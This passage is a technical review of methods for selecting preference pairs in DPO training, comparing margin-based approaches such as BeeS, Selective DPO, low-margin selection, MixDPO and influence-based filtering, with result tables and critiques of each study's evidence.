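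Random flips cannot do this, because they are equally likely to hit any pair. They weaken the general pattern without replacing it. The simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* illustrate the difference. With random flips and normally distributed features, plain DPO still learned the right direction of preference and only underestimated its strength. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature and the features had a skewed distribution, the learned direction itself was wrong. The table gives the angle between the learned and the true direction in that case:

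| Share of labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | Fit to the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

Correcting labels by margin helped a little at low flip rates and not at all at 40%, when the model had become too biased for its margins to expose the errors. An external reward model is also an imperfect check on the margins. Cho and colleagues found that the flip weight predicted the reward model's disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779, but reward models are also trained on preference data and may reproduce the annotators' habits.

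Having people relabel a random sample of pairs more carefully, without seeing the original labels, would give more reliable evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest relabeling 5% of the data, using human experts or a stronger model, to estimate the overall error rate. Sampling flagged and unflagged pairs separately would also give the precision of the cut and the number of errors it misses. None of the three 2026 methods has been tested this way on natural label errors.

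## Selection experiments that keep large-margin or easily learned pairs

Margins might help a developer choose which pairs to train on, even if they are a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Researchers test this by training models on subsets of pairs, one of them chosen by margin, and comparing the models' answers. Two methods from 2025, BeeS and Selective DPO, keep pairs with large margins or a low held-out loss, and both usually produced better chat models than training on all the data. The strongest evidence is for the claim that pairs with very negative margins make bad training data. It is less clear that pairs with the largest margins are the best, and on one dataset choosing those pairs did much worse than choosing at random.

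### How a selection experiment works

The researcher scores every pair, for example by its margin under a model trained on other data, and ranks the pairs by score. The researcher then trains a fresh copy of the starting model on one part of the ranking, and a judge rates the trained model's answers.

The most important baseline for a selected subset is a random subset of the same size, because a small subset can beat the full dataset even when its pairs are picked at random. In one experiment on TL;DR, a model trained on 2,000 random pairs won 46.5% of its comparisons, while a model trained on all 92,858 pairs won 36.75%. With the same number of passes, the full run takes 46 times as many steps, and Rafailov and colleagues found that many TL;DR runs got worse after the first quarter of the data. A smaller dataset can therefore help simply by ending training sooner.

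Training a model on the lowest-scoring pairs also helps test the score. If that model were as good as one trained on the highest-scoring pairs, the score would have no bearing on a pair's value.

### The argument for large margins

*Less is More* introduced BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection) with a theoretical argument about noise. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and assumes that labels depend on the true margin plus a random error:

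P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(true margin + error)

A model fitted to such labels learns weights that are too small, an effect the paper calls parameter shrinkage. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The better response then wins with probability σ(4), or 98%, in half the cases and σ(0), or 50%, in the other half. Its overall probability of winning is 74%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.05, about half the true one. The logistic curve is flatter above 2 than below it, so a positive error adds less to the probability than a negative error takes away. If the errors are very large, the labels are nearly random and the best weights are near zero. Random label flips also shrink the ideal margin.

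Selecting pairs with a large observed margin (true margin plus error) makes the fitted weights larger. Errors seldom reverse the label on such pairs, and the selection favours pairs whose error happened to be positive, so their labels look more clear-cut than they should. BeeS aims to offset the shrinkage with this parameter inflation.

The argument gives the direction of each bias but not its size, so it doesn't show that the biases cancel. It also assumes that the danger is overly small margins, but a flexible model with one label per pair can drive its margins to infinity. *Less is More* partly acknowledges this. If the model can rank all the selected pairs correctly, scaling up the weights keeps reducing the loss, so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

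### How BeeS scores a pair

BeeS combines an implicit and an external margin:

1. Train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs.
2. Use the small model before and after this training to compute an implicit margin (without β) for every pair in the dataset. Compute an external margin with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.
3. Convert each margin into a rough probability that the label is correct.
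4. Combine the two probabilities, and train the target model on the pairs that score highest.

UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so roughly 97% of the implicit margins are held-out.

For step 3, BeeS limits each margin m to a range from L to U and rescales it:

p = (m − L) / (U − L)

L is −2, and U lies near the top of the distribution, so that outliers don't dominate. Step 4 applies Bayes' rule to the two results, on the assumption that the two sources make independent errors:

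combined p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

With an invented U of 6 for both sources, the rule gives these scores:

| Implicit margin | External margin | p₁ | p₂ | Combined p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

The pair with two fairly large margins ranks above the pair with one very large margin and one of zero. A margin of −2 from either source rules out a pair almost regardless of the other margin. In this example, a margin of zero counts as evidence against the label because the neutral point is 2, halfway between L and U. The combined p is therefore useful for ranking pairs but is not a calibrated probability.

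### Agreement across models and with external rewards

Implicit margins from different language models agree fairly well. *Less is More* found a strong correlation between the margins of a 1B and a 3B Llama model on several datasets, so BeeS can use a small model to choose data for a larger one. Similarly, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used held-out loss to measure difficulty and found that pairs that were easy for a 3B model were mostly easy for 7B and 14B models too.

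The agreement between models has limits. Gao and colleagues also trained a 7B model on pairs ranked by a 3B model, and it performed slightly worse than when the 7B model ranked the pairs itself. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected pairs separately for several models and found that the selections overlapped more within a model family than between families.

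*Less is More* found minimal correlation between implicit and external margins on all four datasets it examined, and many pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult thirds by held-out loss, then compared the external margins of each third using a reward model and GPT-4's ratings. Difficult pairs tended to have lower margins, but the distributions overlapped so much that neither score was enough to identify them.

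Two good measures of the same preference should agree, so when the external and implicit margins disagree on a pair, either could be wrong. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which a reward model scored the incorrect answer 6.2 higher, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. External reward models also disagree with each other. Developers often sample several answers and pair the best with the worst according to one reward model. In *Less is More*, a second reward model of similar quality gave many of these pairs margins close to zero.

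### Results by size and sign of the margin

To compare the scores, *Less is More* trained Llama-3.2-3B separately on sets of 2,000 pairs taken from the top of each ranking, the region around zero, or the bottom. Each run made two passes over its pairs, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The win rates on UltraFeedback are high because the comparison answers came from an old model, text-davinci-003.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback |
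|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Most positive implicit margins | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Near-zero implicit margins | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| Most positive external margins | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Near-zero external margins | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
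| BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

On UltraFeedback, the win rate falls steadily as the selected pairs go from the most positive implicit margins to the most negative, with random pairs between the positive and near-zero groups. The standard error from using 805 test prompts is about 1.3 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain these differences. However, each result comes from a single training run.

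The low win rates for pairs with negative margins don't prove that the labels are wrong, since minority opinions could also produce them. The same caveat applies to the reward models trained on the lowest-ranked pairs of Anthropic HH. Either way, such pairs are bad training data for a developer who wants the majority's preference.

On TL;DR, choosing pairs by the most positive implicit margin alone did almost 16 points worse than choosing at random, and also worse than choosing pairs with near-zero margins. The paper doesn't explain why. The small model may have learned something from its 2,000 pairs that has little to do with good summaries, in which case a large margin would show only that a pair fits what it learned.

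BeeS nevertheless reached a win rate of 83.25% on TL;DR, far higher than selection by either of the two margins it combines. One possible reason is that implicit margins are better for ruling pairs out than for picking the best ones. Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave very low win rates on all three datasets, whereas training on those with the most negative external margins was much less harmful on Anthropic HH. Repeated runs would be needed to check whether the gain on TL;DR is partly luck.

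A second experiment used a larger model, Llama-3-8B, and 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data. Half the runs used a version of UltraFeedback with responses that Llama itself had written. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model and data | Random | External | Implicit | BeeS | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 12.33% | 16.61% | 19.33% | 19.53% | 17.32% |
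| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.74% | 26.28% | 29.71% | 30.03% | 28.64% |
| Base, Llama's responses | 11.58% | 21.11% | 18.88% | 21.67% | 19.92% |
| Instruct, Llama's responses | 31.51% | 35.10% | 33.71% | 36.36% | 32.31% |

Here selecting pairs by implicit margin beat random selection in all four settings, by about 2 to 7 points. On the original UltraFeedback, adding the external margin improved on implicit margins alone by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. *Less is More* reports that BeeS gains around 4 points over the full dataset. This is true of the raw win rate, but the length-controlled gain ranges from 1.4 to 4.1 points.

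Training on a tenth of the data also matched or beat training on all of it for other models. With BeeS, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B and from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but hardly changed for Qwen-2.5-14B, from 50.0% to 50.2%. These three comparisons don't include a random subset, so some of the gain could come from shorter training.

Training on large-margin pairs can also degrade a model's outputs if β is low. At β = 0.01, training on the 6,000 pairs with the largest margins sometimes made Llama and Mistral models produce repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of rejected responses fell from about −600 to −4,600. The margin reached about 30 because the rejected responses' log-probability fell further, even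 though both kinds of response became much less likely. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data prevented the breakdown.

### Models learn negative-margin pairs just as fast

*Less is More* also tracked the training loss on each subset. The loss fell equally quickly for the most positive and most negative pairs, even though the two resulting models behaved in opposite ways. It fell more slowly for the near-zero pairs and levelled off at a higher value.

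The DPO loss is symmetric. Every pair starts at a margin of zero, and swapping all the labels in a dataset only reverses the direction of training. If the negative-margin pairs share a consistent pattern, such as labels that favor the worse answer, a model can learn it as easily as the opposite pattern. A fast drop in training loss therefore suggests that the labels are consistent with each other, but it is not evidence that they are correct.

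Whether a pair is hard to learn depends on which other pairs are in the training set. In the full dataset, training on the majority lowers these same pairs' margins while training on their own labels raises them, so the model fits them late or not at all.

### Selective DPO and the learned step

Gao and colleagues approached selection through difficulty. They define a held-out pair's learned step as the point in training after which its margin stays above a threshold:

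learned step = the smallest t₀ such that m(t) > 0.4 for every step t after t₀

A pair whose margin reaches 0.5 at step 100, drops to 0.2 at step 300 and stays above 0.4 from step 450 onward has a learned step of 450. A margin of 0.4 gives the label a probability of 60%. At β = 0.01, the value in the main runs, it requires a log-ratio difference of 40 nats. Because the model never trains on the pair, the learned step reflects how soon the model learns the preference from other data.

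Gao and colleagues measured learned steps for 300 UltraFeedback test pairs in 40 runs, using four models and ten subsets of training data for each. The pairs became learnable in much the same order every time, despite the different data and random seeds. They take this as evidence that difficulty is a real property of the pairs. But a wrongly labelled pair would also be learned late in every run, because the rest of the data contradicts it each time. The stable order therefore shows that something about a pair makes it late, but doesn't identify the cause.

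Computing the learned step requires checking every pair after every update, so Selective DPO uses held-out loss instead:

1. Split the training data into two random halves, train a model on each half with DPO, and measure its loss on the pairs in the other half.
2. Do this three times with different splits, which gives six models and three held-out losses per pair.
3. Average the three losses, keep the half of the data with the lowest averages, and train the final model on it from easiest to hardest.

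For any one model, this is the same as ranking pairs by held-out margin. The rank correlation between held-out loss and the learned step was 0.92 to 0.93 for all four models. But the ranking takes a lot of compute, since training six models on half the data each amounts to three passes over the full dataset.

### What dropping the hard half gained and cost

The headline result of Gao and colleagues is a gain of 9–16% on AlpacaEval 2. The figures are absolute differences in the raw win rate:

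| Model | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The raw win rate rose by a relative 131% for Mistral and 63% for Llama. The gains are smaller with length control, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They also took the DPO results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning DPO, so differences in the training setup may account for part of the gain.

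Their other experiments have better controls. They trained four models on two datasets with three seeds each, and scored the answers at checkpoints with a reward model. When the pairs were ordered from easy to hard, answer quality rose at first and fell once training reached the hard pairs. Runs in random order did worse than runs on easy pairs alone. Midway through a random-order run, the model has seen a random half of the data, so these runs also control for subset size. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs and not from the order of the rest.

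Selective DPO made the models worse at some tasks. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, while the other three models scored between 1 and 6 points lower than with DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also point out that mathematics is common among the hard pairs. Filtering by held-out loss can therefore remove most examples of one kind of task, and a chat benchmark may not reveal the effect.

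### Do hard pairs exceed the model's capacity?

Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs are harmful because they exceed the model's capacity. On this view, the labels are mostly right, but a small model can't learn what makes one response better. Other possible explanations are that many of the labels are wrong or that the two responses are about equally good.

To test whether wrong labels explained the decline in quality, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a dataset of about 7,000, and the decline remained. This is weaker evidence against wrong labels than it appears, since reversal helps only when most of the reversed labels were wrong. If 30% of the labels in the hardest 40% were wrong, those pairs would contribute 12 errors per 100 pairs in the dataset. Reversing them all would raise that to 28, so quality would not recover even though wrong labels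 were a serious problem. Gao and colleagues also reversed only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, which raised the raw win rate by no more than 0.6 points, but reward models are unreliable on such pairs.

Their examples suggest that the hardest pairs are often mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation. The rejected response adds only that, while the chosen response also adds an unrequested paragraph of travel writing. The easiest pairs show the reverse pattern, with a plain answer chosen over one full of giggles and bounces. A model has trouble with the hardest pairs because most of the dataset teaches it the opposite preference. Learning to prefer the chatty answer hardly requires more capacity. *Less is More* supports this reading because its models learn negative-margin pairs quickly, whereas the loss should fall slowly on pairs beyond a model's ability.

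Examples further down the ranking, around the 60th percentile of difficulty, are correctly labeled. They include adding two large numbers and translating from Japanese into Filipino, and the model's limited capacity is a plausible explanation for their difficulty. So the hard half probably mixes pairs that contradict the rest of the data with pairs that require a skill the model lacks.

The main evidence that model capacity matters comes from a comparison of model sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on pairs ordered from easy to hard, with ten runs per size, and fitted a parabola to answer quality. Quality peaked after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. If all the harmful pairs were mislabelled, there would be no obvious reason for larger models to benefit from more of them.

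But in a run ordered by difficulty, the model has also had more training by the time it reaches the harder pairs. Larger models also took longer to degrade in Rafailov and colleagues' study of overoptimisation, where the data were not ordered by difficulty. A later peak could therefore mean that the larger model tolerates more training, or more noise, without being any better at learning from the hard pairs. Training each model size on random subsets of the same lengths would help to separate these explanations.

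Ambiguity is also hard to rule out as an explanation. *RA-DPO* (2026), a study of sexism detection, used data that recorded how many annotators had supported each label. When it trained only on ambiguous pairs, the loss stayed at 0.693, the value for an untrained model. The pairs with near-zero margins in *Less is More*, whose loss levelled off at a high value, could also be ambiguous. A more direct test would be to have several people relabel the hardest pairs, then train models of different sizes only on the pairs where the annotators agree. If capacity is the problem, those pairs should still harm small models but help large ones.

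### Whether the largest margins mark the best pairs

Selective DPO and BeeS both remove the lowest-ranked pairs, but their results give weaker support for keeping only the highest-ranked ones. Gao and colleagues found that training on too small a share of easy pairs also gave worse results. Zhang and colleagues remove pairs from both ends of the ranking.

One selection experiment began by dividing 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence, an estimate of how much training on one pair reduces the loss on a validation set. Influence is the inner product of the pair's gradient with the average validation gradient, so it is large when both push the model in the same direction. Two small models then continued training on each third. With low-influence pairs, the loss on test pairs rose and the mean test margin fell below zero. With medium-influence pairs, both measures improved steadily.

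The high-influence pairs gave a more misleading result, because the mean test margin kept rising while the test loss first fell and then rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a small group of test pairs whose margins grew very large while margins shrank for many other pairs, which dominated the loss.

Computing influence takes about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1B model, which is too slow for a large dataset, so Zhang and colleagues instead keep pairs in the middle range of two scores that are faster to compute. One is the implicit margin after a short warm-up, and the other is how much training on the validation set lowers the pair's loss. The margin's correlation with influence was as high as 0.67 early in training but only 0.06 after five passes in one model, perhaps because the model had memorised the labels by then.

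The combined rule kept 64% of UltraFeedback for two 8B models. These are their length-controlled win rates against the starting model on UltraFeedback test prompts:

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| Middle of both scores, 64% | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| The pairs that the rule dropped | 64.3% | 54.8% |

The dropped pairs did worst, but they were also the smallest set and came from both ends of the ranking, so the table doesn't show how harmful the large-margin pairs were by themselves. Using both scores also worked better than using the margin alone. Other methods, such as the one in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), keep the pairs with small implicit margins.

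Large margins may be less useful when the labels are fresh. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the current model writes the responses and a judge labels them during training. The researchers chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, and then the response pairs with the largest margin in either direction. Across models of up to 7B parameters, this did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in general ability in Gemma-2B, the most fragile model.

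Unlike in BeeS, the judge labelled each pair after selection, so the margin could not filter out labels that contradicted it. Such filtering may account for much of the benefit of BeeS. Oh and colleagues offer another explanation, that responses from the current model are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

Selection also makes the training data less varied, which can hurt performance more than the label errors it removes. *RA-DPO* compared 554 pairs chosen for the reliability of their labels with 554 random ones. A Llama model scored 3.3 points lower with the reliable pairs. Replacing every label with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator changed 17% of the labels in the random set but lowered its score by only 1.7 points. The cleaner subsets also had a lower training loss, but this did not lead to better test results.

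## Selection experiments that keep small-margin pairs, and why results disagree

Some researchers have had success with the pairs that BeeS and Selective DPO discard. One method keeps only the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins, and it beat random selection by about one point on AlpacaEval 2. Another keeps every pair but trains on near-ties with a different loss. These results seem to conflict with the case for large margins, largely because the studies calculate margins differently and so pick out different pairs. But the studies do disagree about whether pairs with negative implicit margins are harmful or useful.

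### Keeping the lowest tenth

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, by Xuan Qi, Rongwu Xu and Zhijing Jin, treats a low margin as a sign that a pair is difficult and therefore worth learning from. The method computes each pair's margin using a public preference-trained model, LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final, as the policy and the fine-tuned model that preceded it as the reference. It keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, which can then be used to train a different model.

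Qi, Xu and Jin tested this on SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human comparisons, and on three datasets with machine-made labels: UltraFeedback, Skywork (77,000 pairs) and RLHFlow (100,000 pairs). Their baselines were the full dataset, a random 10%, and 10% chosen by each of three other methods. ZIP picks text that is hard to compress, DiverseEvol picks examples unlike those already selected, and Selective DPO, as they describe it, picks pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty. But Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out loss and keeps half of them, so this baseline's weak results are little evidence about the original method.

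They trained reward models from Gemma-2-2B and measured accuracy on RewardBench. They also ran DPO on Tulu-3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on example answers, and had GPT-4o judge the AlpacaEval 2 answers:

| Dataset | Reward model accuracy: lowest 10% | Random 10% | Full | Length-controlled win rate after DPO: lowest 10% | Random 10% | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
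| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The lowest tenth beat a random tenth in all eight comparisons. The four gains after DPO are only 0.9 to 1.3 points, though, and the standard error of a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts is about 1.4 points. Any one of these gains could be chance, although all four are positive.

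The evidence that the subset beats the full data is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that reward models trained on the subset beat those trained on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases, but its results table shows this in 11 of 20 cases (55%). On RewardBench's reasoning questions, reward models trained on the selected pairs did worse than those trained on random pairs for three of the four datasets.

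Some of the advantage over random selection may come from length. On Skywork, the selected pairs had longer responses than average, and taking the longest 10% of pairs gave 73.0% accuracy, about a quarter of the way from random selection to the paper's method. Dividing each implicit reward by response length before ranking gave 74.2%. The choice of model used to compute the margins mattered less, since Gemma 2 and Tulu-3 models gave 74.9% and 75.0%.

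### Where the gradient argument fails

Qi, Xu and Jin justify the method by the gradient weight σ(−m). This weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero, and their own equations give its limit as 1, yet they say it is largest when the margin is zero. They set negative margins aside on the grounds that well-aligned preference data should have none.

But their method ranks pairs by signed margin, from most negative up. If the selector gives at least 10% of pairs a negative margin, every selected pair has a negative margin. The paper doesn't report that share, but Razin and colleagues found an average implicit reward accuracy of only 64.6% on UltraFeedback test pairs. The method therefore probably selects pairs on which an aligned model clearly disagrees with the label. Selecting near-ties would require ranking by the absolute value of the margin.

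The argument also calculates the weight from the wrong model's margins. Those margins come from the selector, but every pair starts the new training run with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. The size of a pair's gradient also depends on how much the gradients of the two responses differ, which the weight doesn't measure, and a large gradient doesn't help if the label is wrong.

The paper also argues that a label is most informative when the model's prediction is closest to 50%. The information from a label does peak there, at a margin of zero, but it is useful only if the model is unsure because it has more to learn. If annotators are evenly split, the label is random and a prediction near 50% is correct.

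One of the paper's own experiments suggests that the most negative pairs are harmful. It trained reward models on different shares of SHP, always starting from the lowest margin:

| Share of SHP kept | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 70.6% |
| 15% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 70.1% |

The lowest 5% did 6 points worse than a random 10%. Having less data probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 7,700 pairs from Skywork were enough to reach 75.9%. A fair comparison would have used a random 5% of SHP.

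### Training on near-ties with a different loss

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that near-ties are useful but that DPO is the wrong way to learn from them. Their method, MixDPO, is unrelated to Imai and colleagues' method of the same name, which learns a distribution of β. Pang, Zhu and colleagues use an external margin, the gap between the scores that an AI judge gave the two responses when Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback. It therefore needs no extra computation and is never negative.

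When Pang and colleagues ran DPO separately on pairs with large, medium and small gaps, AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell as the gap narrowed. They suspected likelihood displacement, since DPO can make both responses less likely when they are similar. But the chosen response in a near-tie may still be a good answer to imitate. MixDPO therefore works as follows:

1. Sort the pairs from the largest score gap to the smallest.
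2. Train with DPO on the pairs whose gap is at least τ.
3. On the remaining pairs, ignore the rejected response and train on the chosen one with the ordinary supervised loss.

For a chosen response of T tokens, the supervised loss is

loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

With τ = 0.5, the last step covers 7,387 pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback. The main runs made one pass at β = 0.01, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

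| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 8.85% | 30.43% | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 5.14% | 4.72% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 3.91% | 5.47% | 4.98 |
| Mistral-7B | MixDPO | 7.67% | 6.71% | 5.55 |

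MixDPO did best on both benchmarks, but on Arena-Hard the Llama model did worse with MixDPO than with DPO. Pang and colleagues credit the supervised stage with curbing long answers, but the large difference between Llama's raw and length-controlled win rates suggests that its answers were still long. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral scored 38.5% with MixDPO, the same as before preference training. It scored 30.5% after DPO and 28.5% after Selective DPO.

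The most direct evidence for keeping near-ties comes from three runs that began with the same DPO stage on the easier pairs. One run stopped there, one continued with DPO on the near-ties, and one switched to a supervised loss on the near-ties' chosen responses. The supervised run had the best length-controlled win rate and lost little in raw win rate. But no run used supervised training on a random set of chosen responses, so the benefit may not be specific to near-ties.

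The result also depends on the threshold. Raising τ to 1 cut Llama's length-controlled win rate to 6.48%. Raising it to 1.5 sent about half the pairs to the supervised stage and gave a win rate of 3.80%, almost the same as the starting model's 3.73%. Supervised training on all chosen responses, with no DPO, gave 0.27%.

Pang and colleagues tested robustness to noisy scores by swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so DPO trained on the hardest pairs and the supervised stage used slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%, below plain DPO, and the raw win rate from 36.65% to 30.31%. They describe this as a setting with 10% of pairs mislabelled and conclude that the method remains competitive. But the swap changes how they train on the swapped pairs without flipping any labels, and most of the length-controlled gain disappeared.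 The drop could come from using DPO on the hardest pairs, supervised training on the easier ones, or both.

Other measures of difficulty gave mixed results. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 7.05% when difficulty was measured by a reward model's margin and 8.75% when it was measured by the distance between the responses' embeddings, both below DPO's. These runs used one-tenth of the main run's learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reward-model scores worked about as well as an AI judge's ratings (29.02% against 29.47%), and both did better than DPO (19.53%).

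The paper also tested Razin and colleagues' CHES score outside safety training. DPO on UltraFeedback filtered by this score reached a length-controlled win rate of 6.16% with half the pairs kept and 8.13% with 90% kept. DPO on the full dataset reached 9.37%, so filtering out pairs that risk displacement did not help general instruction-following here.

### Why the middle of the ranking did best

Zhang and colleagues, whose influence study removed pairs from both ends of the ranking, found that pairs of middling influence gave the steadiest improvement. Under DPO, their influence score for a pair is

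influence = β × σ(−m) × (v · (g₊ − g₋))

Here g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and v is the average direction that lowers the loss on validation pairs. A strongly negative score means that the pair's update would raise that loss. If the model already gives a pair a large margin, the weight σ(−m) is tiny and the score is close to zero, whatever the direction of the update. The middle group therefore includes pairs that the model has already learned, and it may do well partly because further training on them changes the model little.

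Zhang and colleagues explain the poor results at the top by errors in the validation labels. They treat measured influence as true influence plus a random error, so the correlation between true and measured influence is

√(V / (V + E))

where V is the variance of true influence and E that of the error. If the two are equal, the correlation is 0.71, and some pairs at the top are there by luck. But this alone doesn't make middling pairs better. In a simple model with normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring pairs still have the highest true influence on average. The overfitting that Zhang and colleagues observed after training on the top group is better evidence against it. Mixing more medium-influence pairs into the top and bottom groups did not remove the problem.

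In practice, the method replaces influence with two scores, the implicit margin and the loss difference. The loss difference is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation pairs. If that copy had taken one small gradient step, the loss difference would be proportional to influence. Real training takes many steps, but the correlation was still as high as 0.80. Computing both scores took about 5 minutes for 5,000 pairs and a 1B model.

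The margins come from a model that has already made one pass over the same pairs, so they are not held-out and may partly reflect memorisation. For the 8B models, the method drops the top and bottom tenth by each score and keeps the 64% that survive both cuts. It then retrains for two passes at β = 0.1. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the starting model on UltraFeedback prompts:

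| Model | All pairs | Middle 80% by margin | Middle 80% by loss difference | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.9% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% |

Selecting by margin alone barely changed the win rates of the two 8B models but raised those of the smaller Pythia models by 5 to 8 points. Adding the margin to the loss difference raised every win rate by another 1.6 to 3.3 points. The margin seems to contain some useful information, but most of the gain for the larger models came from the validation data.

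The method still worked fairly well when that validation data contained errors. With 40% of the validation labels flipped, Llama's win rate was 79.0%, which was lower than with clean validation labels but still slightly higher than with training on the full dataset.

The paper's headline gains are relative percentages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported improvement of 11.42% across four benchmarks is about 8.8 percentage points.

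### What a margin leaves out

A margin is a difference, so it can be the same for an excellent answer paired with a good one as for a mediocre answer paired with a bad one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether this matters. They collected five responses per UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tulu-3-8B on different combinations. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds:

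| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered the win rate by 2.9 points, while replacing the best chosen response with a low-quality one lowered it by 10.7. The best–high and low–worst pairs both consist of responses adjacent in the ranking, yet their win rates differ by almost 8 points.

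A more controlled test kept the chosen responses identical and swapped only the rejected ones. The win rate fell by 1.4 points in one dataset when the average reward gap narrowed from 3.54 to 1.92, and by 0.8 points in another when the gap narrowed from 4.51 to 1.34. When the gap stayed nearly constant and the chosen responses improved, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

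π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

This formula gives little probability to responses that are almost never chosen, so it often makes little difference which bad answers the dataset rejects. The chosen responses have more influence because they determine where the ratio can be high. The rejected responses must still differ from the chosen ones, because if the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy learns nothing.

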